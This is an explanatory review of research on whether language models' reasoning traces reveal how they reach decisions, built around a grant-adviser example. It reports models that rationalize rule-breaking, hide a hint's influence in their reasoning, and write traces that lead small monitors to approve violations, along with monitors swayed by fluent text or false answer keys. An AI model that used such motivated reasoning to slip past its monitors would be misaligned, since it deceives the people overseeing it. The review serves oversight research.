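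The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says that apparent second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The rates support a weaker claim, because confident traces still contained nearly half as many per step as the comparison group, which also included traces where confidence stayed middling without a large shift. When the researchers looked for a shift in the probe's reading within ten steps of each second thought, the results varied with the model, the questions and the size of the window. An apparent second thought is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the trace, but it doesn't reliably show when.

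### Timing the answer step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues studied the timing of decisions in nine open models across seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, a method that needs no training. A model's last operation converts its activations into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that operation to activations from the middle of the computation to show which token would be most probable at that point.

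At the end of each reasoning step, researchers checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, which they counted as commitment, and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended far more on the type of problem than on the model. On a set of planning problems called ProsQA, no model exceeded 37% agreement.

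Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches as "confabulated steps", meaning that the two checks disagreed and the answer's probability barely moved. These steps need not contain anything false. Li and colleagues interpret them mostly as text written after the model had settled on its answer. In a sample of 314 traces containing such steps, the committed answer never changed during those steps.

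The 58% shouldn't be read as the share of mismatches that came after a decision, for two reasons. First, the logit lens tracked the correct answer rather than the model's final answer. A model that has settled on a wrong answer therefore counts as uncommitted, and if the correct answer never shows up in either the logit lens or the written trace, the model gets a perfect agreement score. Second, for a step to count as confabulated, the probability of the correct answer only has to be steady, not high. A passing mention of the correct option therefore counts even when the model gives that option almost no probability.

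Li and colleagues tested this more directly by cutting traces at a confabulated step and asking the models for the answer. Across 2,088 traces, the models were right 7.8 percentage points more often than when the traces were cut at a random step, which suggests that the remaining text was unnecessary. But some advantage was expected, because the researchers had picked the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable. The advantage over cutting at a nearby step was 2.8 points. It reached 8 points on logical deduction puzzles and disappeared on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, so here too the redundant text was mainly on problems with simple answers.

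Li and colleagues also report that traces helped accuracy more where the two checks agreed less, with a correlation of −0.42. Without the ProsQA problems, the correlation is +0.09, so its apparent conflict with Cox and colleagues' finding that early answers accompany unhelpful traces depends on those problems.

### Why an early answer may not be a predetermined one

Suppose a probe predicts the grant adviser's recommendations with an AUC of 0.90 before the adviser has written a word. This wouldn't prove that the adviser's reasoning has no effect on its recommendations, because the probe could be detecting something about the file instead of a decision the adviser has already made.

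Say she tested 100 applications from arts charities and 100 from health charities. The adviser reasoned carefully about each one and declined 90 of the arts applications and 10 of the health ones. A probe that detected only whether the charity worked in the arts would have an AUC of 0.90, even though it could not tell one arts application from another. A probe that detected only how complicated an application was could also score well if the adviser usually declined complicated ones. She can check for the topic effect by scoring the probe separately on arts and health charities. If it detects only the topic, its AUC will fall to 0.5 in each group.

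This problem affects some published experiments more than others. In one of the tool-calling benchmarks, some prompts list no tools, and a probe could do well on those just by detecting the empty list. The questions in *Reasoning Theater* are less vulnerable, because knowing that a question is about chemistry does not help in choosing between options A and D. Cox and colleagues examined which words their probe directions corresponded to, and for anachronisms these included "impossible". They conclude that the probes detect general concepts rather than a specific plan to answer "A". When the question is whether a scene is impossible, detecting that concept is practically the same as detecting the answer. A similar concept in the grant adviser, such as "risky", might be only one consideration among several.

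Steering does not entirely solve the problem. If working in the arts really does count against a charity, then pushing the activations towards "arts" will produce more refusals, even if the adviser had not yet decided when the researcher read the activations.

Even when a probe detects an early preference for one answer, its score is a poor measure of how firm that preference is. The probes of Cox and colleagues were almost perfect on both anachronisms and social behaviour, but traces with a planted mistake changed more than half of each model's answers on anachronisms and only 10% to 38% on social behaviour. Models also change their preferences without interference. In the tool-calling study, the decision the probe detected before the trace matched the one it detected at the end a little over 80% of the time, so some early preferences probably did not last. In one of R1's traces, on a Python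 question, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. When the difference between versions came up at step 38, both the text and the probe's reading switched to another answer.

An early, firm answer is not a fault when the question is easy. For example, one of the anachronism questions describes a soldier speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that identifies the anachronism immediately needs no further reasoning, but its trace can still help a reader who missed it.

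More importantly, the model has already processed the whole prompt when the researcher takes the first reading, so its early answer can depend on conditions in the prompt. If the soldier had spoken into a radio, the early answer would presumably have been different. The adviser's early answer may depend on the audited accounts in the same way. Suppose a probe gives "fund" a 7% chance before the trace when the accounts are missing and 88% when they are in the file, and the final recommendations match. The adviser then decides before it writes, so its reasoning is post-hoc, but the accounts do affect the decision and the charity would do well to send them. If the probe gives 7% in both cases, the accounts have made no difference by the time the adviser starts writing. The officer can find out whether they make a difference later by letting the adviser finish both recommendations.

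## What hedges and signs of second thoughts show

Most people who use a model can't read its activations, so they tend to judge its reasoning by its wording. The grant adviser might write, "The reserves seem thin, though perhaps that is normal for a young charity. Wait, maybe I am being too strict about the accounts. On balance, I recommend declining." An officer will probably think the decision was closer than if the adviser had written, "The charity has no audited accounts. I recommend declining." The first text contains hedges (words that express doubt, such as "seem" and "perhaps") and an apparent second thought, introduced by "wait". Several researchers have counted such words and compared the counts with the models' decisions.

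### Verdicts that change with the telling

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was to blame. They gave these to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and it explained its verdict in one paragraph.

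Another model then rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways meant to leave the underlying conflict unchanged. Three of the rewrites made trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, either by removing the forum's slang from the first-person account or by retelling it in the third person. The other six added a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." Two people checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

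Even when the text was identical, three runs on the same dilemma did not all agree 8.3% of the time on average. The trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than this baseline. The persuasive sentences changed 10.8%, and the new points of view changed 24.3%. Some of that last figure may come from changes to the instructions and verdict labels, which the researchers also reworded to suit each point of view.

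Instructions alone can change a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the same dilemmas. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. For these tests, the researchers chose equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, which gave them more finely balanced dilemmas than the forum usually has. Removing the instructions changed 55.0%, but a model had to sort the free-form advice into verdicts, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time.

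In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. In one rewrite, he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong instead of asking whether he had, and three of the four blamed him. They explained that he was being paternalistic or failing to respect her autonomy, although he had treated her exactly the same way in the original. Someone who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the ending affected the verdict, just as they would have no reason to suspect that criteria had been chosen for the outcome they give.

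These changes show that something other than the stated reasons affected the verdicts. They don't mean that the verdicts were predetermined, since a model with a fixed conclusion would never change its verdict. The question is whether the wording contained any sign of this other influence.

### Counting hedges

To measure how confident an explanation sounded, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words from two short lists. One contained hedges ("seems", "might", "perhaps", "unclear") and the other contained boosters, which express certainty ("clearly", "obviously", "definitely"). The score is

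net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

A 100-word explanation with one booster and three hedges scores −2. The count excludes words that follow a negation, such as "clearly" in "not clearly", but it includes only part of a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure."

The researchers left "reasonable" and similar words off the lists because none of the 200 uses they read expressed doubt. They also left out "would" and "should", which often describe hypothetical cases, and "however" and "although", which mostly organise the text. These choices were sensible for measuring doubt, but they mean that "I would recommend funding if the charity supplied audited accounts" contains no hedges. A hedge count of this kind therefore can't detect a conditional framework or show whether the condition is effective.

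The scores also moved the wrong way for anyone hoping to use hedges as a warning of an unstable verdict:

| Change to the dilemma | Verdicts changed | Change in net stance |
|---|---|---|
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% | +0.082 |
| Retold in the first person without forum slang | 21.3% | +0.048 |
| Narrator reports that others blame them | 11.6% | −0.046 |
| Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% | +0.031 |
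| Trivial edits | 6.9% to 8.1% | −0.025 to 0.000 |

The models sounded most confident about the third-person versions, where their verdicts had changed most often. The differences are also tiny. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so a change of 0.082 means about one extra booster, or one fewer hedge, in every 13 explanations. The researchers could detect this across thousands of texts, but it is too small to help judge a single explanation.

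### Strong and weak verification

Reasoning traces are longer than these explanations, so they have more room for second thoughts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 traces from three reasoning models, using 1,200 of the dilemmas and three sets of instructions. They looked for verification, meaning that a model checks its conclusion against the facts, reconsiders its first leaning or makes the best case for the side it ends up blaming. They called verification strong if it engaged with the case in a way that could have changed the verdict, and weak if it only added hedges.

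Two people independently coded 100 traces. They agreed in 94.9% of cases on whether verification was present and in 89.5% on whether it was strong or weak. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.90 for presence and 0.77 for strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash then coded the full set. It matched the human judgements of strength 85% of the time in one comparison and 79% in another.

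So people can apply the distinction consistently, but they may still be wrong about what could have changed a verdict. Testing that would require changing the facts the model was checking and running it again. Gemini also had access to the final verdict while coding, and a second thought may look weaker to a reader who already knows it didn't change the verdict.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
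|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that take a side early | 51.2% | 55.1% | 68.4% |
| Traces with any verification | 85.1% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Traces with strong verification | 50.0% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Traces with weak verification | 35.1% | 64.1% | 72.0% |
| Fall in hedging from trace to explanation | 3% | 34% | 31% |
| Verdicts changed by rewrites | 18.3% | 18.7% | 22.9% |
| Same verdict under all three sets of instructions | 69.2% | 61.3% | 64.0% |

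The three models' traces contained second thoughts about equally often, but the kinds differed. In QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 94.8% of the traces with verification relied on simple reconsideration, often a string of "but wait" interjections. Claude more often corrected itself or argued the other side's case.

Even so, strong verification didn't clearly make verdicts steadier. Claude produced it more than twice as often as R1, yet the rewrites changed about the same share of each model's verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe QwQ as the least stable model, which is true for the rewrites, but R1's verdicts were less consistent than QwQ's when the instructions changed. Turning on Claude's extended thinking raised its agreement across instructions only from 67.8% to 69.2%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the steadiest verdicts of the four reasoning models tested, but its traces are hidden,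 so nobody could check how it verified.

Verification was more informative about the dilemma, since models seem to write more second thoughts about cases that are hard for them. The verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time where verification appeared under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76.2% where it never appeared. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that when one model verified on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time. But they give the overall rate of verification as 45.8% in one place and 85.6% in another, and if the higher figure is right, the models would overlap this much by chance.

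QwQ hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, or about 14 in a trace of average length. Its hedging fell by 31% from the trace to the explanation. An officer who reads only the final explanation from QwQ or R1 will therefore see less doubt than the trace contained. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since people also sound surer when reporting a decision than when making it.

### When a model takes a side

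The researchers also measured how early each trace favoured a verdict. A word search for the first phrase favouring one side suggested that this usually didn't happen early. Only 8.9% of traces had such a phrase in the first 15% of the text, and on average it came just past the middle. But when Gemini assessed the traces by meaning, it found that 58.3% favoured one side in the first third of the analysis, before both parties had been properly considered.

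van Nuenen and Sachdeva see this as a gap between surface and substance, in which models sound as if they are still deliberating after they have chosen a side. But much of the gap comes from what they measured. Many traces begin by summarising the dilemma, which pushes the first opinion further down the page. When the researchers skipped the summary and searched the first third of the analysis, the word search gave 58.2%, almost exactly Gemini's figure. (The two methods may still have picked out different traces.) Anyone timing a decision from the text should therefore start the clock where the summary ends. And as with early answers inside the model, taking a side early doesn't mean that the model would have taken the same side on different facts.

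### Second thoughts after the answer has settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) asked whether second thoughts become rarer once a model has settled on an answer. They tested three open reasoning models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on problems in mathematics, logic and science.

Like Lanham and colleagues, they cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer, usually by adding "Therefore, the final answer is". Each time, they recorded the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the start of its answer. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest value of

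pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

For example, if the confidence after each of the first five sentences is 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.91 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence. Real traces often had a single large jump like this. In GPT-OSS, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS, depending on the problems. Confidence stayed high after the boundary.

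The researchers then counted the sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. These words were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a "wait" doesn't indicate that the answer is still open. For example, roughly 12% of Qwen's sentences began with "but" both before and after the boundary. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in two of the models, but no word's frequency shifted consistently in all three.

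The later second thoughts may still have been real checks. The researchers located the boundary after the trace had finished. If a "wait" leads the model to find a mistake and change its answer, the jump in confidence towards the new answer will usually become the boundary, and that "wait" will fall before it. The second thoughts after the boundary are therefore mostly checks that found nothing wrong. Such a check is still real if the model would have noticed a mistake had there been one.

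Scalena and colleagues came closer to testing this when they altered numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on competition mathematics. Changing a fifth of the numbers after the boundary left the answer the same in 95% of runs, while changing a fifth of those up to the boundary did so in only 61%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because in the second case the researchers also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have recovered. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs, so later text with enough errors could still affect it. The researchers call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. This is a fair description of the original text, but not of the heavily altered versions.

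### Reconciling the two results on backtracking

Boppana and colleagues found fewer signs of second thoughts in traces where R1 was confident throughout. That can be true even if "wait" is equally common on both sides of the boundary, because their finding compares different traces, while the comparison across the boundary is between parts of the same trace.

Suppose a model expresses second thoughts in 2% of its sentences on easy problems and 5% on hard ones, at a constant rate within each problem. Comparing easy problems with hard ones would show that second thoughts are much more common when the model is unsure, but comparing the beginning of a hard trace with its end would show no difference. Scalena and colleagues almost entirely compared parts of the same trace on hard problems, because they excluded every problem the model could solve without written reasoning. That removed most of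 the traces in which it would have been confident from the start.

The two teams also counted different things. Boppana and colleagues had a model read each step and mark real reversals and reconsiderations, while Scalena and colleagues counted opening words. A sentence like "But the charity also has an experienced director" begins with "but" and only adds another consideration. Counting many such sentences would hide a change in the number of real second thoughts. This can't be the whole explanation, because "wait" is less ambiguous and its frequency didn't shift consistently either.

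The type of problem may also matter. It makes sense to check a long calculation after reaching a result, but a recall question often leaves nothing to rework. Applying both counting methods to the same traces would show how much each difference contributes. The results already agree on timing, however, since neither team found that a second thought reliably shows when the answer changes.

### Conditional promises in people

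Like hedges and second thoughts, a conditional might itself be a warning sign, and there is some evidence for this in people. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) studied a television game show with large prizes, in which contestants played a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other by defecting. The contestants could say whatever they liked before choosing, and nothing they said was binding.

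The researchers expected people who planned to defect to avoid an outright lie by choosing statements they could later interpret as true, such as "I'll cooperate if I can trust you" rather than "I will cooperate." They found that contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were indeed less likely to cooperate.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Someone who sincerely promises to cooperate if the other player does will defect when she expects to be betrayed, without breaking her word. Even if contestants used conditions as cover, they did so because they disliked lying, and a language model may not share that dislike. The grant adviser may use "if" because advice in its training data usually does. The result is a reason to test conditional statements, but not evidence that a particular one is false.

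*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study that cites the game show, suggests a better guide than wording. It analysed a similar game in which 42 students played repeated rounds against chatbots and could talk to them before each decision. In the games analysed, students defected after 27.6% of their announcements that they would cooperate. Eight language models then tried to predict each decision. When the models read the conversation from a round in which a student had announced a decision, they usually predicted that the student would follow through. This raised their accuracy from 76% to 95% when the student kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when the student broke it.

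The models' predictions improved when the researchers also listed what each student had said and then done in every earlier round. When a student announced a choice that went against their previous choices in that game, the models had estimated a 69% chance that the student would keep their word. With the list, the estimate fell to 40%, which was the true rate, although there were only 53 such rounds.

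### What an officer can use

For the officer, the most useful textual sign is a trace that keeps returning to the same difficulty, because this suggests that the case is hard for the model and that another run might turn out differently. An early verdict with no second thoughts is weak evidence that another run would give the same result. If she has time to retest only a few applications, she might include some of both kinds. She could use the ones with repeated doubts to find out which changes to an application alter the decision, and the ones with early verdicts to check whether the decision can change at all.

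Strong verification is also useful because it identifies the fact or argument that is supposed to matter, so she knows what to change in the next test. A "wait" with nothing specific after it doesn't help her choose. She can learn essentially nothing about whether the charity should pay for an audit from the number of hedges in one explanation, where "wait" appears in a trace, or the mere presence of "if".

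## How well a reader can judge a single reasoning text

Counting words doesn't capture what a trace argues, but a careful reader can check whether each step follows from the last and whether the model has stretched a rule to fit its conclusion. This is slow, and participants in a study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on diagnosing errors in traces, complained that traces were too long and repetitive to follow. In practice, another model often does the reading.

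### A model trained against its later instructions

To test such readers, researchers need traces with known faults. Howe and Carroll produced some by training Llama 3 8B Instruct towards five objectives, one at a time: complying with harmful requests, choosing a risky option, choosing a safe one, taking a payoff now, and waiting for a larger one.

For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning and an answer. A second copy of Llama scored compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 10. For the other objectives, a response scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 otherwise. The researchers labelled the best response to each prompt "chosen" and the worst "rejected", then used the KTO method to make the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. They repeated this for ten rounds and did not directly reward how the model justified its choices.

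Each version then received 58 to 62 new prompts, along with the written principles that called for the opposite. Two traces show how the model reinterpreted those principles. In one, the principles favoured the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate benefit and played down the principle about creating value by remarking that it might not need the item in a year. In the other, it argued that writing a racist essay would do good because the essay would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

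The main test prompt may have encouraged such arguments, because it told the model to give its view of the correct response before working through the principles (except in the tests on harmful requests). Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one pass and knew from the start that it would have to address the principles. That is true, but the model still had a stated view to defend when it reached the principles. Results from a stricter prompt, which told the model only to follow the principles, are better evidence. With that prompt, the model obeyed more often on average, but in most settings it still obeyed less as training went on, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

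### Scoring traces from 1 to 5

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the judge, scoring the traces from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). It received the principles, the user's prompt and the model's reasoning, along with an explanation of motivated reasoning and some signs to look for, such as logical jumps and vague statements. Howe and Carroll had tried two other models as judges, but both refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests.

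To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. One of the other four pairs was at opposite ends of the scale. Agreement within one point is fairly easy to reach on a five-point scale, since a judge that always answered 4 would be within a point of every 3, 4 and 5. The more informative figure is the Cohen's kappa of 0.802 for ratings grouped into 1–2 and 3–5. Splitting the scale between 3 and 4 gave 0.864.

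This is good agreement, but the check was narrow. All 50 traces came from the eighth round of training for a single objective (taking the payoff now), and the human rater was an author of the study. Both raters could see the principles, so either could have given a trace a high score simply because it argued for the forbidden option. The scores for motivated reasoning rose as obedience fell, but this would happen whether the judge was detecting strained arguments or disobedience. Comparing scores only among traces that broke the principles would help separate these two explanations.

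### When reading the reasoning misleads the reader

Howe and Carroll also gave a monitor the simpler task of deciding whether a response followed the spirit of the principles. The monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct without the extra training. It judged each response twice, once from the principles and the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. The researchers counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning.

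The number of such cases rose over training for all five objectives, but the traces may not have become more persuasive. The trained model also broke its principles more often, so the monitor had more violations to misjudge. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning. It therefore shows that a trace can mislead a small monitor, but not that the monitor was worse overall with traces than without.

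With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, only 0 to 2 of about 60 responses produced this error, regardless of training length. The trace about not needing the item in a year was one of the few that Gemini misjudged. Howe and Carroll note that companies usually monitor with small models to save time and money. A small model could pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but it is unlikely to do so when it detects nothing wrong with the trace.

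The grant example suggests how adding a reasoning trace can mislead a reader. Suppose the foundation's principles require the adviser to fund any charity in the region with clean audited accounts, and the adviser declines one that has them. A reader who sees only the principles, the file and the recommendation can easily compare them. Suppose the reader also sees a trace in which the adviser argues that the rule exists to protect donors, that a young charity's accounts can't show how it will cope with a crisis, and that declining therefore serves the rule's purpose. The reader now has to check this interpretation against the original rule, and a weak reader may accept the interpretation without checking.

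### Why polished reasoning is persuasive

The same thing happens when judges only have to decide whether an answer is true. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The table converts the published error figures into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the right answers.

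| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

When they could read the reasoning, Qwen accepted more answers as correct and Claude accepted fewer. Tu and colleagues describe the stronger judges as more selective. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but this gain depended on most of the answers being wrong, which favours a judge that rejects more of them. If half had been right and Claude had made errors at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. On easy arithmetic problems, where 94% of the answers were right, it was the judges that accepted more answers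 that seemed to improve.

To see what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Qwen accepted 91% of answers with the original reasoning, 86% when the irrelevant sentences came at the end, and 61% when they came at the beginning. The answers were the same throughout, so Qwen's original acceptance rate depended partly on how smoothly the reasoning read. Good presentation also swayed strong judges, since every judge accepted more answers when it saw reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B. The judges had to give their verdicts without writing any reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway.

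### Telling influence from agreement

A reader can often tell from the answer alone whether a recommendation breaks a rule. Finding out what led to the recommendation is harder, and the answer alone may be useless for that. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers several times, found that monitors did much worse with only the final answer than with the reasoning. Several of its tasks planted a cue in the prompt, and in some examples the model explained the cue's role in its reasoning but not in its answer.

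In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect an influence that the reasoning did not mention. Like earlier studies, they used multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. Some prompts claimed that an expert favoured the option, some began with an answer the model had supposedly already given, and some marked the option as correct in a line of metadata. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

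The researchers labelled each case by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. Suppose the hint points to B:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

A reader who sees only the hinted response can recognise a resistant case from its answer. Motivated and aligned cases are difficult to tell apart because both end in B. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers excluded traces that contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

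"Motivated" here means that the hint changed the answer. The label doesn't show that the model weighed its reasons unfairly, which is what Howe and Carroll had their judge look for. Some answers may have changed by chance, as moral verdicts sometimes did after trivial edits, but probably only a few, because the models rarely switched to an option that the hint did not favour.

The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the whole exchange, a description of the hint and an instruction to judge whether the model in the exchange would have answered differently without the hint. The probes used activations from the last layer, either before the trace or at its end.

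The probe applied before the trace separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as the monitor that had read the whole trace. The probe applied at the end did better than the monitor, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin also used the early probes to separate motivated cases from resistant and aligned cases combined. The AUC on this task ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, hints and question sets, which is better than guessing but would still produce many errors.

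In one example, Qwen answered A to a science question, then switched to B when the metadata marked B as correct. It argued for B without mentioning the metadata. GPT-5-nano labeled the answer unmotivated, but the probe gave the motivated label a score of 0.954.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. On one set of questions, with Qwen and the expert hint, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell to near chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer, though the probe alone can't prove it.

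The comparison between the probes and the monitor, GPT-5-nano, was uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of exactly these hints and the monitor had only a short instruction. A monitor that knows the subject can also detect a hint's influence without judging the reasoning. If the model gives a wrong hinted answer to the kind of question it usually gets right, the hint probably changed its answer. The monitor's score therefore depends on both its knowledge of the subject and its ability to read reasoning.

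Monitors can also report influence where there was none. In an example from *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the metadata favoured C, and the model wrote that it was confused because its own analysis pointed to B. The monitor reported that the model had relied on the metadata. A monitor could make the same mistake with a grant adviser that openly considers a doubtful reason and rejects it.

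### Readers that agree with people

Researchers can compare a monitor's verdicts with those of human experts without rerunning the model. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The experts could not observe how the models had reached their answers, so they relied on signs in the text. The most common were skipped steps, at 24% of the signs recorded, and selective explanation, at 20%. The experts' agreement was high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle.

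Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave these traces to GPT-4o-mini and compared its scores with the experts' labels. Its AUC was 0.782 overall, 0.830 on traces with correct answers and 0.679 on traces with wrong answers. Calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful would have scored 0.703 overall, so much of GPT-4o-mini's performance could come from spotting wrong answers rather than from judging the reasoning. A grant recommendation has no answer key, so a monitor judging one may not be able to rely on this cue.

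Agreement with experts also can't reveal faults that leave no sign in the text. In one pair of traces from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B first answered an algebra problem incorrectly. When given a hint, it wrote a derivation of the hinted answer that looked sound and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only that derivation would have no reason to label it unfaithful.

### Stronger monitors in 2026

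Most of these monitors are small or now old. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight monitors, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on 237 solutions to hard physics problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, 107 of which contained a real error. The table shows how often five of the monitors reported an error without having the correct answer.

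| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% |

Fable 5 missed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions but rarely raised a false alarm. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost every solution, so it caught nearly all the flawed ones. On average, the eight monitors identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. Some of the monitors' apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, since the human and AI reviewers who prepared the labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time before the lead author settled the disputes.

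When the monitors also received the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. They got no better at catching errors in solutions that reached the right answer, though there were only 24 of these and most of the errors were minor. In one of the two serious cases, a model was asked whether fitting a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. It reasoned about the amplitude instead, and its answer happened to be right because both fall.

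Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Fable 5 flagged errors in 19% of these solutions, down from 83% when no answer was supplied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 27%, down from 84%. Monitors now passed 55% of the solutions in which they had previously found the exact wrong step. When a sound solution disagreed with a supposedly correct answer, monitors flagged errors more often, by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a step in the reasoning. Trusting an answer key is reasonable if the key is usually right, but a monitor that does so may judge the reasoning by its opinion of the conclusion.

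Physics errors are easier to define than motivated reasoning. A trace that includes only the facts against a charity might contain no false step, so these rates don't measure how often Fable 5 would catch such a trace.

### Judging a grant recommendation

The officer should first give a reader only the recommendation, the file and the foundation's principles, and record its verdict. If the reader approves the recommendation only after seeing the reasoning, the officer knows which argument changed the verdict and can check it against the file. The change may be justified, since the reasoning can point to a fact that the reader missed.

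A separate reader should then assess the reasoning without knowing that verdict. If the reader is a model, this only requires a new conversation. The experiments with false answer keys suggest that a reader who believes the recommendation is right will overlook faults in the argument for it.

Both readers need the principles in their original wording, because a trace may restate a rule in a way that favours its conclusion, and a reader can hardly notice the distortion without seeing the original. Howe and Carroll always supplied the principles, so they didn't measure how much this helps.

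The officer should also report how the reader reached its verdicts and how often it is wrong. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces to judge whether each acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces, the same search backed by a panel of models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. The panel method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 models, while Claude ranked it seventh. Much of the disagreement came from traces that mentioned the hint without clearly relying on it, which Claude tended not to count as acknowledgement.

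An error rate also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a jury of models judged analyses of computer code. Even though the jury was given the correct answers, its exact accuracy was lower than if it had always chosen the most common label.

Once the officer knows the error rates, she can correct for them. If a reader flags a share f of all traces, catches a share s of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share e of the good ones, the true share of bad traces is

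p = (f − e) / (s − e).

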